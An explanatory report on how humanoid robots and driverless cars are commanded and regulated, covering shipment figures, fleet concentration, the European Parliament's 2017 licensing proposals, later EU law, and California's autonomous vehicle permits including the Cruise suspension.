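# Licensing, monitoring and dividing control of robots: proposals and working examples

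## How robots are commanded and what can limit a commander

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs, and is built to work in places designed for people, such as shops, warehouses, theme parks and homes. Most of the world's robots are instead factory arms, wheeled carriers and cleaning machines, which tend to stay inside one building under one firm's rules. A robot that can manage stairs, doors and ordinary tools could in principle go wherever a person can, and its makers hope to sell millions. Governments and researchers have therefore begun to ask who should be allowed to use such robots, who should monitor them, and how many one person should be able to direct. Driverless cars and drones raised the same questions earlier, so much of the practical experience with permits and tracking comes from them.

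### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Organisations that count humanoid robots get different numbers. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) reports about 16,000 installed, while Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts production above 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted only about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military machines, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. All of these counts are small compared with the around 542,000 ordinary industrial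 robots that companies installed in 2024.

The numbers for 2026 are much larger. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, and a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted roughly 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total since January to more than 38,000, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). China's industry ministry counted more than 40,000 built in China in the first half alone, with over 100,000 expected for the full year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The ministry counts production and the research firms count shipments, but unsold stock seems unlikely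 to explain a gap that wide. Looser definitions may account for some of it, since the Federation, for example, does not require a humanoid to have legs.

Few of these machines do what most people would call a job. Interact Analysis estimates that only around 10% of the robots built in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small trials. IDC (2026), another market research firm, placed more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, entertainment and research (including the production of training data) still accounted for more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures unless commercial use includes renting robots out to dance at events.

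Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at UC Berkeley, estimates in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* that humanoids capable of practical tasks are at least ten years away. He says the machines walk well and do backflips but remain "very poor at motor skills", which he attributes to a shortage of data. Developers trained today's large language models on what he estimates to be 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoid robots contains about one year. Interact Analysis reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds and expects the commercial turning point only after 2032.

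Ten years may turn out to be too long an estimate for some tasks. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes pharmacies where Galbot's robots have moved from a trial into daily operation, although the Counterpoint analyst it quotes says factory and warehouse work is still at the proof-of-concept stage. Goldberg's objection concerns usefulness, but a robot does not need deft hands to stand in a doorway or carry a camera. Clumsiness also affects control, because a robot that cannot finish a task alone needs help from a person, who may be far away.

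### Who can change what a robot does

Suppose a cleaning company leases a humanoid robot and sends it to an office, where an employee asks it to clear the table in the meeting room. At least seven parties can affect the result.

The employee is closest to the robot and can rephrase the request, stand in the way, or press a stop button if the maker fitted one. She can influence only one robot, and only while she is in the room.

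In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements remotely, typically through a headset, a motion-capture suit or hand controls. The operator may steer every movement, or may watch several robots and take over when one gets stuck. San Francisco residents can already hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics to clean a home or office for $30 an hour, and KQED notes that remote operators supervise the cleaning. Interact Analysis expects most near-term deployments to stay semi-autonomous in this way. It also thinks teleoperated robots will find their first real market in dangerous work and where wages differ sharply between regions, so that a worker in a low-wage city could operate a robot in a high-wage one.

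People near a robot may not know that a human is operating it remotely. At Tesla's robotaxi event in 2024, guests played rock, paper, scissors with the company's Optimus humanoids, took drinks from them and posed for photographs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) writes in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that humans were apparently controlling some of those robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. At least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." In a video from another Tesla event, in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus raised both hands to its head and toppled backwards. Viewers speculated that a remote operator had just taken off a headset. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that AI alone moved the robots in other demonstrations, but viewers cannot confirm or refute this from a video. They would need a minute-by-minute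 record of who was at the controls.

The cleaning company is the robot's operator in a broader sense, meaning the person or organisation that puts a robot to work and directs it day to day. The operator decides where the robot goes, what tasks it may accept and who holds the passwords. The operator may not own the robot. Renting is already common for shows and shop work in China, and Counterpoint Research expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain the leased machines. Such a platform would have access to many customers' robots at once.

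The maker can also change how robots behave by sending them new software through a network, known as an over-the-air update. An update can affect every machine that receives it. The employee could give the same instruction on Monday and Tuesday and get different movements, even though nobody in the office had changed anything. Leju, a firm in Shenzhen, offers training and skill upgrades for its robots through the cloud, and UBTECH, also in Shenzhen, sells robots that can learn skills from each other. Whoever controls the maker controls this channel, which is why Musk's demand for more of the votes at Tesla matters for robots.

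An update may make much of its change to the AI model, the trained program that turns camera images and spoken words into motion. Some makers build their own models. Galbot has developed models for industrial work, and AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, is preparing the third generation of its own. A maker that buys its model from another company gives that company some control over its robots, since the supplier can retrain the model, restrict what it will do or stop providing it.

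All of this travels over a network. Leju's upgrades, for example, run through a partnership with Huawei Cloud. A network provider can slow or cut the connection, and an intruder may be able to read or alter the traffic if the maker has not secured it properly. The maker decides months in advance whether a robot will halt, carry on or sit down when the signal drops.

The state has authority over them and can write conditions into law for every robot on its territory. Chinese officials have proposed a mandatory standard that would require each humanoid to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier. China's commerce ministry and customs have also announced export licences for certain legged robots. A state can also order a maker to send or withhold an update.

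The further a commander is from the robots in this chain, the more of them it can affect. The employee can affect one robot, and everyone can see her do it. The maker, the model supplier and the state can affect thousands, but people nearby would see only that the robots had started to behave differently.

### What makes a fleet different

A fleet is a set of robots that take software, tasks or commands from a common source. IT之家 reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. A fleet of that size can illustrate what the common source does.

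Suppose a thousand owners each run one robot separately, on different software, and each robot has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. About ten robots will fail on a typical day, and the chance that all of them fail on the same day is effectively zero (0.01 to the power of 1,000). If all thousand robots instead run the same software, and it has a 1% chance each day of a fault that affects every robot, the long-run average is still ten failures a day. But all thousand now fail together on one day in a hundred, on average, and none fail on the other days. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 3 to about 100. A thousand robots failing in crowded parks on one afternoon could overwhelm the emergency services, whereas ten would mainly need repairs. Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases, because a careful maker sends an update to a few machines first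 and waits before updating the rest.

Someone who wanted to misuse a thousand separately run robots would have to persuade a thousand operators. Even if each operator had only a 1% chance of refusing, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 23,000. In a fleet that obeys one account, only one person may have to agree. Concentration of control means that one person or a small group can direct many robots in this way, without anyone else's consent.

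The common source also lets a maker that finds a security hole close it in all its robots overnight, while a thousand separate owners would take months and some would never do it. The market is already concentrated. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree, another Chinese maker, shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the top five makers shipped 86%. AgiBot alone shipped around 9,700. If all of those accept its updates, one company's server can reach more humanoids than the Federation counted as sold worldwide in 2025.

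### Permission, observation and division of authority

The checks that lawmakers and researchers have proposed differ in when they act and in what they are meant to stop.

A licence or permit is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity and that the issuer can suspend or withdraw. The issuer sets conditions and examines whether the applicant meets them. Licensing is meant to guard against incompetence, such as a robot that falls on people, an operator who has never practised an emergency stop or a firm with no insurance. As with a driving licence, the main limitation is that the examiner learns whether applicants are competent but very little about what they will do with the licence.

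Observation is meant to detect harm that would otherwise go unnoticed while robots are in use. Registration records a robot and the party responsible for it in an official list, without assessing whether the robot is fit for use. Remote identification is a signal that transmits a working machine's identity and position, so that a police officer can find out whose it is without catching it. Logs record who commanded what and when, and inspectors can compare them with the machine. Because any single record may fail or be held by the company it would embarrass, some proposals call for layered monitoring, in which several separate watchers or records are used so that one can detect what another misses. Monitoring also requires someone with the power to act on what the watchers find.

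Actual rules often mix the two. Ray Mueller, a supervisor in San Mateo County, California, wants to require permits for commercial humanoids, largely because the applications would give the county data on where the robots are. He told KQED that the measure is not meant to put guardrails on the technology, so the permit would serve mainly as a register.

Dividing authority addresses abuse by the rightful commander, which permits and records mostly do not. Under multi-party authorisation, an order takes effect only when a set number of separate people approve it. Authority can also be divided by buying robots or models from several suppliers, so that no one company's update reaches them all, or by giving a court, a regulator or some other outsider a veto. However, approvals take time, which matters when a robot is about to hurt someone. Using several suppliers requires several sets of spare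 parts and creates more chances of a security hole, and a veto gives part of the control to whoever holds it.

Suppose a security company has 500 humanoids guarding public buildings in one city. Every robot has a valid permit, and the company's supervisors have passed the required course. Each robot broadcasts its number and position, and a city office receives the logs live. One evening the company's owner orders all 500 to the council building to keep the councillors out until a vote on his contract has lapsed. No alarm goes off, because the order comes from the correct account. An official at the city office sees the robots converging on the building and knows who sent them. He can suspend their permits, but that won't stop them, because they take their orders from the owner. If the software had required a second approval from outside the company for any order to more than twenty robots,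 someone could have refused the order before any robot moved.

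## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal to license robot designers and users

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted to ask for EU-wide laws on robots, and attached two model "licences" to its request, one for robot designers and one for users. Hardly anyone was selling humanoids then, and the members were thinking of care robots, surgical robots, drones and driverless cars, but most of what they wrote would apply equally to a humanoid in a shop.

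The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws, but under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. The text the Parliament adopted created no legal duties for anyone. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) puts the vote at 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official European Parliament summary, puts it at 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

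### What the Parliament asked for

Much of the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* concerns who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Members feared that once robots learned from experience, courts would struggle to trace an injury to a particular maker, owner or user. They wanted a directive on liability, and several of their other requests would have helped make one workable.

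The proposal included an EU-wide register of advanced robots, limited to "specific categories" that the Commission would choose. Under one option, each robot's registration number would link it to a compensation fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and the limits of their liability for property damage. This would help a customer knocked over by a robot in a shop find out where to seek compensation.

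The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, staffed by regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. The agency would monitor how people used robots, identify good standards, recommend rules and possibly run the register. The Parliament did not ask that the agency be able to grant or withdraw permission to operate a robot.

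To help investigate accidents, Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording what the machine did and the logic behind its decisions. Investigators would also have access to source code and construction details when needed. Producers would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a fund would compensate victims of uninsured robots. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally responsible for damage they caused. This could have helped manufacturers avoid liability by shifting it to a robot with no money, but Parliament added that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

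The annex contains a charter made up of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and the two licences. The engineers' code takes its main principles, such as doing no harm and respecting informed choice, from medical ethics. It also includes reversibility, which means that a robot's program should contain a model of which actions the robot can undo and how. For example, the program should distinguish putting a vase on the wrong shelf, which the robot can undo, from dropping it, which the robot cannot.

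### What the licences required

The licence for designers lists thirteen duties. An inspector could check for some of them, but several are too general to test, such as taking European values into account before, during and after the design process.

Under the proposal, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", provided these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The clause doesn't specify who may use the switch. A button on a robot's back lets a bystander stop that one machine, while a remote switch lets the maker stop every machine it has sold. A remote switch is useful after a bad update, but it also gives the maker, or anyone who breaks into its servers, power over all its customers.

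Designers should also make the steps in a robot's decisions traceable afterwards and provide explanations suited to experts, operators and ordinary users. This has become harder than the members probably expected. In many newer robots, a trained neural network turns camera images directly into movements, and engineers can't always extract a chain of reasons from it. A log can still record the camera images, the software version and the arm's movements, which might be enough to settle a claim.

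People should be able to tell that a robot is a robot. A designer who wants to try out a robot in real surroundings, or to bring people into the design work, should also get a research ethics committee's approval first. This clause comes closest to requiring permission in advance, because the committee can refuse. Under the accompanying code, the committee should also consider withdrawing approval from a study that turns out to be unethical. But the clause covers only research and testing, so a designer who had finished testing would need no further approval to sell the robot.

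The licence for users has eight clauses, some of which give users rights. They may operate a robot without fear of physical or psychological harm, and may expect it to do any task it was explicitly designed for. In return, they should respect other people's privacy, for example by turning off video monitoring during intimate procedures. They may not collect or disclose personal information without explicit consent, use a robot in ways that breach legal or ethical principles, or modify one "to enable it to function as a weapon".

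This last clause is the only limit on modification. A user could replace the software, remove a speed limit or connect the robot to a hundred others without breaching it, as long as the result was not a weapon. A humanoid that can hold a kitchen knife could be used as a weapon without modification. Neither licence restricts how many robots one person may command.

The Parliament did not intend any of these duties to bind people directly. It described the engineers' code as voluntary and offered the licences as models, and it asked the Commission only to take the charter's principles into account when proposing laws. No office would issue the licences or test applicants, and nobody could lose one. They are closer to the terms people accept when they install software than to a driving licence. The Parliament wanted binding law for the definition of a smart robot, the register, the insurance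 scheme with its fund, and the rules on liability. In a separate paragraph on medicine, it also called for minimum professional requirements that surgeons must meet before using a surgical robot, which resemble a real operator's licence much more than the proposed licence for users does.

### The case for permission in advance

Under a pure liability system, a company may sell any robot and must pay for the harm the robot causes. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but only if victims can find the responsible party, prove their case and collect the money.

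Suppose a start-up has €2 million in assets and sells a robot with a 1% chance of a fault that would cause €50 million of injuries. The expected harm is €500,000, so a €100,000 safeguard that removed the fault would be worth its price to society. But the start-up can lose at most its €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €20,000, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If victims prove their case only one time in four, the expected loss falls to €5,000. A licensing authority could refuse to let the robot onto the market without the safeguard.

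Proof may be the harder problem. In Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published in 2014, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned of "victims without perpetrators", people hurt by robots whose behaviour no human intended or foresaw. He cited Toyota drivers' reports that their cars had accelerated on their own. The US road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the pedals, but it lacked the expertise to rule out a software fault and had to ask NASA, which cleared the software in 2011. An injured driver trying to prove a software fault couldn't call on NASA. But the example also weakens the case for licensing, because an agency that couldn't assess the software after the crashes could hardly have assessed it before the cars went on sale.

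Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as a death. The problem is worse with a fleet of robots, because one faulty update can injure many people before the first claim reaches a court. A license could require makers to send each update to a few robots first.

The Parliament's other requests would deal with much of this without licensing. Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay victims, and an insurer that expects to pay €500,000 will charge accordingly or insist on the €100,000 safeguard. It can also keep a dangerous robot off the market by refusing cover, much as a licensing office would. Black boxes and access to source code would help victims prove their claims. These measures would still leave the problems of irreparable harm and of deliberate misuse by someone who doesn't expect to be caught or doesn't care. The argument for requiring permission in advance is therefore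 strong for large fleets and for robots that could easily kill someone, but rather weak for robot vacuum cleaners.

### Objections to licensing

A licensing law has to specify what needs a licence, and lawmakers have not agreed on what a robot is. The Parliament's criteria were a physical body, no biological life, autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, and an ability to adapt to the surroundings. Learning was optional, so a robotic lawnmower would probably qualify. Calo describes a definition that proved too broad in the first US law on driverless cars, which Nevada passed in 2011. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaced a human operator in any way. That included ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, so the state had to repeal the definition and write another. The writer Cory Doctorow doubted that defining robots in law made sense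 at all, since he could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo answered that robots act on the world physically. An American whose word processor destroys an important document generally cannot sue the software company, but the doctrine that protects the company does not cover bodily injury.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty by licensing an activity instead of a kind of machine. They could require a permit to run any self-moving machine above a certain weight and speed in a public place, as California does for driverless cars on public roads. But such rules miss whatever lawmakers did not foresee, so someone would have to keep revising the list of licensed activities. Calo observed, for example, that laws on drones left out wall-climbing robots, which can carry the same cameras.

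Licensing also costs small firms more per robot. If an outside assessment costs €200,000, a company that sells 10,000 robots pays €20 for each, and a company that sells 100 pays €2,000. To reduce this burden, the Parliament proposed that a maker should need testing, certification and approval in only one EU country. A licensing system can also reserve the expensive checks for the most dangerous machines. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes this approach in the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment for high-risk machinery and lets makers assess lower-risk products themselves. The firm expects changes in the definition of "high-risk" to increase costs for some businesses. A small maker of a dangerous robot would still be at a disadvantage, which seems hard to avoid without subsidising the assessment or accepting a less thorough one.

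Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. Calo accepts that this happens but replies that it has little to do with robotics. That seems too quick, because in a young industry most of the people who understand the machines work for the makers, and officials may hope to work there later. Established companies may even want regulation. Calo attributes Google's lobbying for driverless car rules in Nevada to a wish for legal certainty, but an established company may also welcome a licence that its rivals can't afford. A licensing office could copy some protections from the Parliament's code for ethics committees, such as reviewers who are independent of the project, rules against conflicts of interest, and members from outside the field. It could also publish its reasons for each decision, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

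The most important objection for control of robots is that licensing could leave fewer companies in charge of more machines. If the cost of approval drives out small makers, the remaining companies' updates will reach a larger share of all robots. The Parliament noted that robotics might concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority, but it put nothing about this in the licences. The humanoid market has become concentrated without any such licensing, but licensing could make it more so.

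Some of the resolution's less noticed requests would have the opposite effect. Members wanted open standards, so that customers would not be locked into one supplier, and a legal right to reverse-engineer products. They also suggested requiring makers of vital medical devices to deposit source code and design instructions with independent bodies, which could provide repairs and updates if the supplier stopped. A similar deposit for humanoids would keep a fleet's owner from depending entirely on its maker, although someone could steal the extra copy of the code. Licence conditions could also become stricter as a fleet grows. Ten robots might need only insurance and a trained supervisor, while a thousand might need a second person, outside the company, to approve certain commands.

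### Two American proposals for a commission

Calo wanted the United States to have a permanent robotics agency, but not one that issued licences. His Federal Robotics Commission would start with a few engineers and some experts in law and policy. It would advise other agencies on driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and trading algorithms, help federal and state lawmakers, fund basic research and file expert court briefs. Calo thought it "highly undesirable" to subject robotics to general enforcement so early, and had previously argued that makers of open robot platforms should be immune from liability for what their users do.

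Calo's main argument was that each agency was developing its expertise on robots separately, and what one learned did not reach the others. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* was sceptical, pointing to bureaucratic precedents. Calo gave sceptics some support by describing his commission as the "kernel" of a body that might eventually regulate the technology "in earnest". Whether that is a defect depends on whether one thinks robots will need regulating. If they will, it is better for the regulator to have already spent ten years learning about them.

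Congress has not created Calo's agency. In February 2026 three members of the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 7334, the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), which has a similar name but a different purpose. It would set up an 18-member Commission on American Leadership in Robotics, with twelve members chosen by congressional leaders and six by the president. The commission would study competitiveness, foreign policies, supply chains, investment and the workforce. It would produce an interim report after one year and a final report after two, then close 18 months later. The bill does not list safety, liability or misuse as subjects, although the commission could study them under "any other matters". Unlike Calo's plan, the bill makes no particular place for lawyers or public policy specialists, because members must be experts in robotics or its applications.

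The bill defines robotics in five alternative ways. One covers any machine that can sense its environment, process the information and act directly on its surroundings. This is almost Calo's own definition, and it would include an automatic door. Such a broad definition does little harm in this bill because it only determines what the commission may study, but a licensing law with the same wording would require permission for automatic doors.

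Demaitre (2026), in *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress*, quotes support for the commission from Boston Dynamics and Agility, two US makers of legged robots, and from the industry's main trade association. Four senators introduced a companion bill on 4 June, according to the U.S. Congress record, and an amendment filed that month in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would create a separate commission on robotics for the Department of Defense. On 22 July the trade body AUVSI (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the original bill. If passed, it would lead to recommendations to Congress on how to build more robots, but would not require anyone to get permission to use one.

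### What became EU law

The Commission announced several initiatives in a paper replying to the Parliament on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, these concerned product liability, product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. The resulting laws took years to write, and several start to apply only in the coming months.

The AI Act of 2024 contains the rules closest to the designers' licence. Makers of "high-risk" AI systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and they must show that a system complies before they sell it. Unlike the 2017 duties, these carry fines. The Act also created a public database of certain high-risk systems, which lists products rather than individual robots. The Commission set up an AI Office, but not the robotics agency that the Parliament wanted.

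A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because it has a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for machines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must instead write AI requirements for machines into delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* concludes that the protection has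 moved rather than disappeared, but whether this is right will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

The AI Act's duties for sensitive uses will still apply, but later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

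The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the omnibus. It requires outside assessment of machines in which self-learning software performs a safety function. It also requires protection against tampering and a record of the safety software versions that makers or owners install after the sale, which is a modest form of the traceability the Parliament wanted. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that industry representatives asked to delay the requirements on tampering and control systems until 11 December 2027 because the technical standards were late.

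The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with the Parliament's main concern, liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software now counts as a product, and a maker can be liable for defects introduced by its updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market takes on the maker's liability, so the law covers many more modifications than the Parliament's clause on weapons did. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

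Suppose a cleaning company in Germany buys newly made humanoids in February 2027. The maker must comply with the Machinery Regulation, and an employee injured by a robot can sue the maker under the new liability rules. The company must follow workplace safety and data protection law, as any employer does. But none of these EU laws requires it to hold an operator's licence or to register or insure the robots, however many it buys.

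## California's permits for driverless cars

California has licensed one kind of robot since September 2014, when its first rules on testing self-driving cars took effect, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. A company that runs a driverless car on a Californian road without a permit breaks the law, whereas the European Parliament's model licences were not binding. In 2023 the state suspended the permits of one of its two main operators. Like many humanoids, a driverless taxi moves among strangers, gets its software from its maker and depends on a person in a distant office when it gets stuck, though it can't climb stairs or pick anything up.

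California issues the permits to manufacturers, a term that also covers firms that fit self-driving equipment to other companies' cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops self-driving software and runs driverless taxis, so its permits cover both the maker and the operator.

### Four permissions from two agencies

A company that wants to sell driverless taxi rides needs four permissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the first three, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, grants the last.

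First, the company tests with a person in the driver's seat. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must already have tested the cars off public roads and show it could pay $5 million in damages. It gives the DMV each car's identification number and software version. It also describes its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Each test driver needs an individual permit, a nearly clean driving record and training on the system.

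Once the company has driven 50,000 miles in self-driving mode under the first permit, it may apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat. Those miles must be within its "operational design domain", meaning the streets, speeds, hours and weather for which it designed the system. The company submits its crash and failure reports, certifies that it will monitor every car continuously, and writes a plan for how police and firefighters should approach and disable a car. It must tell the local authorities where, when and with how many cars it will test, but it does not need their approval. Members of the public may ride, but the company may not charge them.

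The third permission is for deployment, which means running the cars outside a testing programme. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver if the company wants to deploy without one. The company must update the software when traffic law changes, and certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe. It must notify local authorities again, but no longer has to give the number of cars. Before granting the permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as Inside Global Tech points out.

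A company with a DMV permit still needs any other permissions that apply to it. To charge passengers for driverless rides, it must also submit a passenger safety plan and get the commission's approval.

The 50,000-mile requirement can miss even a very dangerous car. Suppose human drivers in city traffic have about three injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the figures Waymo's researchers have used. They would average 0.15 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would average 1.5, but would have a better than one in five chance of finishing with none. A driver who takes over in time makes that outcome more likely. The 500,000 miles that heavy trucks must complete at each stage would almost certainly reveal a vehicle that dangerous.

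Much therefore depends on the safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the current rules, which the state approved in April 2026, the DMV accepts that no single safety standard exists for these systems. Each company explains which standards it followed and describes its evidence, but need not submit all of it. The DMV may consult outside experts. Even so, earlier applicants faced less scrutiny. The previous rules, as described in PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), relied heavily on the company's own certificates, including one stating that it was satisfied with its tests.

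The permits also do little to limit fleet size. A driverless testing permit costs $3,600 for the first ten cars and $50 for each additional ten, so a permit for a thousand cars costs $8,550.

### The Cruise crash and suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. City officials objected, and the fire department had recorded driverless cars getting in its way more than 50 times that year. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

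On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver hit a woman crossing the street in central San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The DMV later said that Cruise had played it a video that ended with the first stop, and that nobody had mentioned the second movement. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report found that staff had intended officials to learn of the dragging from the video, and that a bad internet connection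 had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The report did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission also suspended the permission it had given Cruise. Cruise could still test with a driver. On 26 October Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

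The financial penalties came much later. The commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, which had never resumed driverless rides.

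The taxi's cameras had recorded everything, so Cruise knew within hours what had happened, but the DMV depended on Cruise to show it the footage. The DMV found out because a second agency had better information. Layered monitoring should work this way, although luck played a part here. The suspension then removed every driverless Cruise car from Californian roads within a day, which made sense because they shared the software that had failed. A $112,500 fine would hardly have done that. But the permit process had not caught the fault beforehand, and General Motors, not the DMV, ended the service permanently.

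The 2026 rules fix only part of this problem. Companies must give the DMV the full crash reports they send to NHTSA, and the DMV can suspend a permit if a company fails to answer its questions. But the required recorder need only save the 30 seconds before a collision, so the DMV would still have to ask for video of what happened afterwards, such as the Cruise taxi dragging the woman.

### Cars that stop in the road

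On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

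It is cautious for a single car to wait for advice at a confusing junction, but when hundreds wait at once, they block the streets that fire engines need. The cars all depended on the same group of helpers, which was large enough for an ordinary day but not for so many requests at once. They had no common software fault in the usual sense.

Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes two more cases. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of power in San Francisco's holiday traffic and had to be towed. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting.

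Four days after the holiday, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars. It had found "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). It told the companies to make fixing this a priority and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to address significant safety problems.

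### Who can now give orders to a fleet

In the cases that worried NHTSA, the people with the authority to clear a street could not move the driverless cars in it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a partial fix, announced in April and based on a 2024 state law. Local emergency officials can now send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official sets how long the closure lasts and can extend it.

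This gives people outside the company direct but narrow control over a whole fleet. The official can only send cars away from a place, so an impostor could not use the message to gather a hundred cars outside a police station. But the definition of an emergency official is broad, including dispatchers and police officers, and nobody has to approve the message before it takes effect. An officer could close off a neighbourhood to keep passengers away from a protest, and the company would have to comply before it could object. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

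Since 1 July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and each driverless car must have a two-way voice link. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can send the company a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

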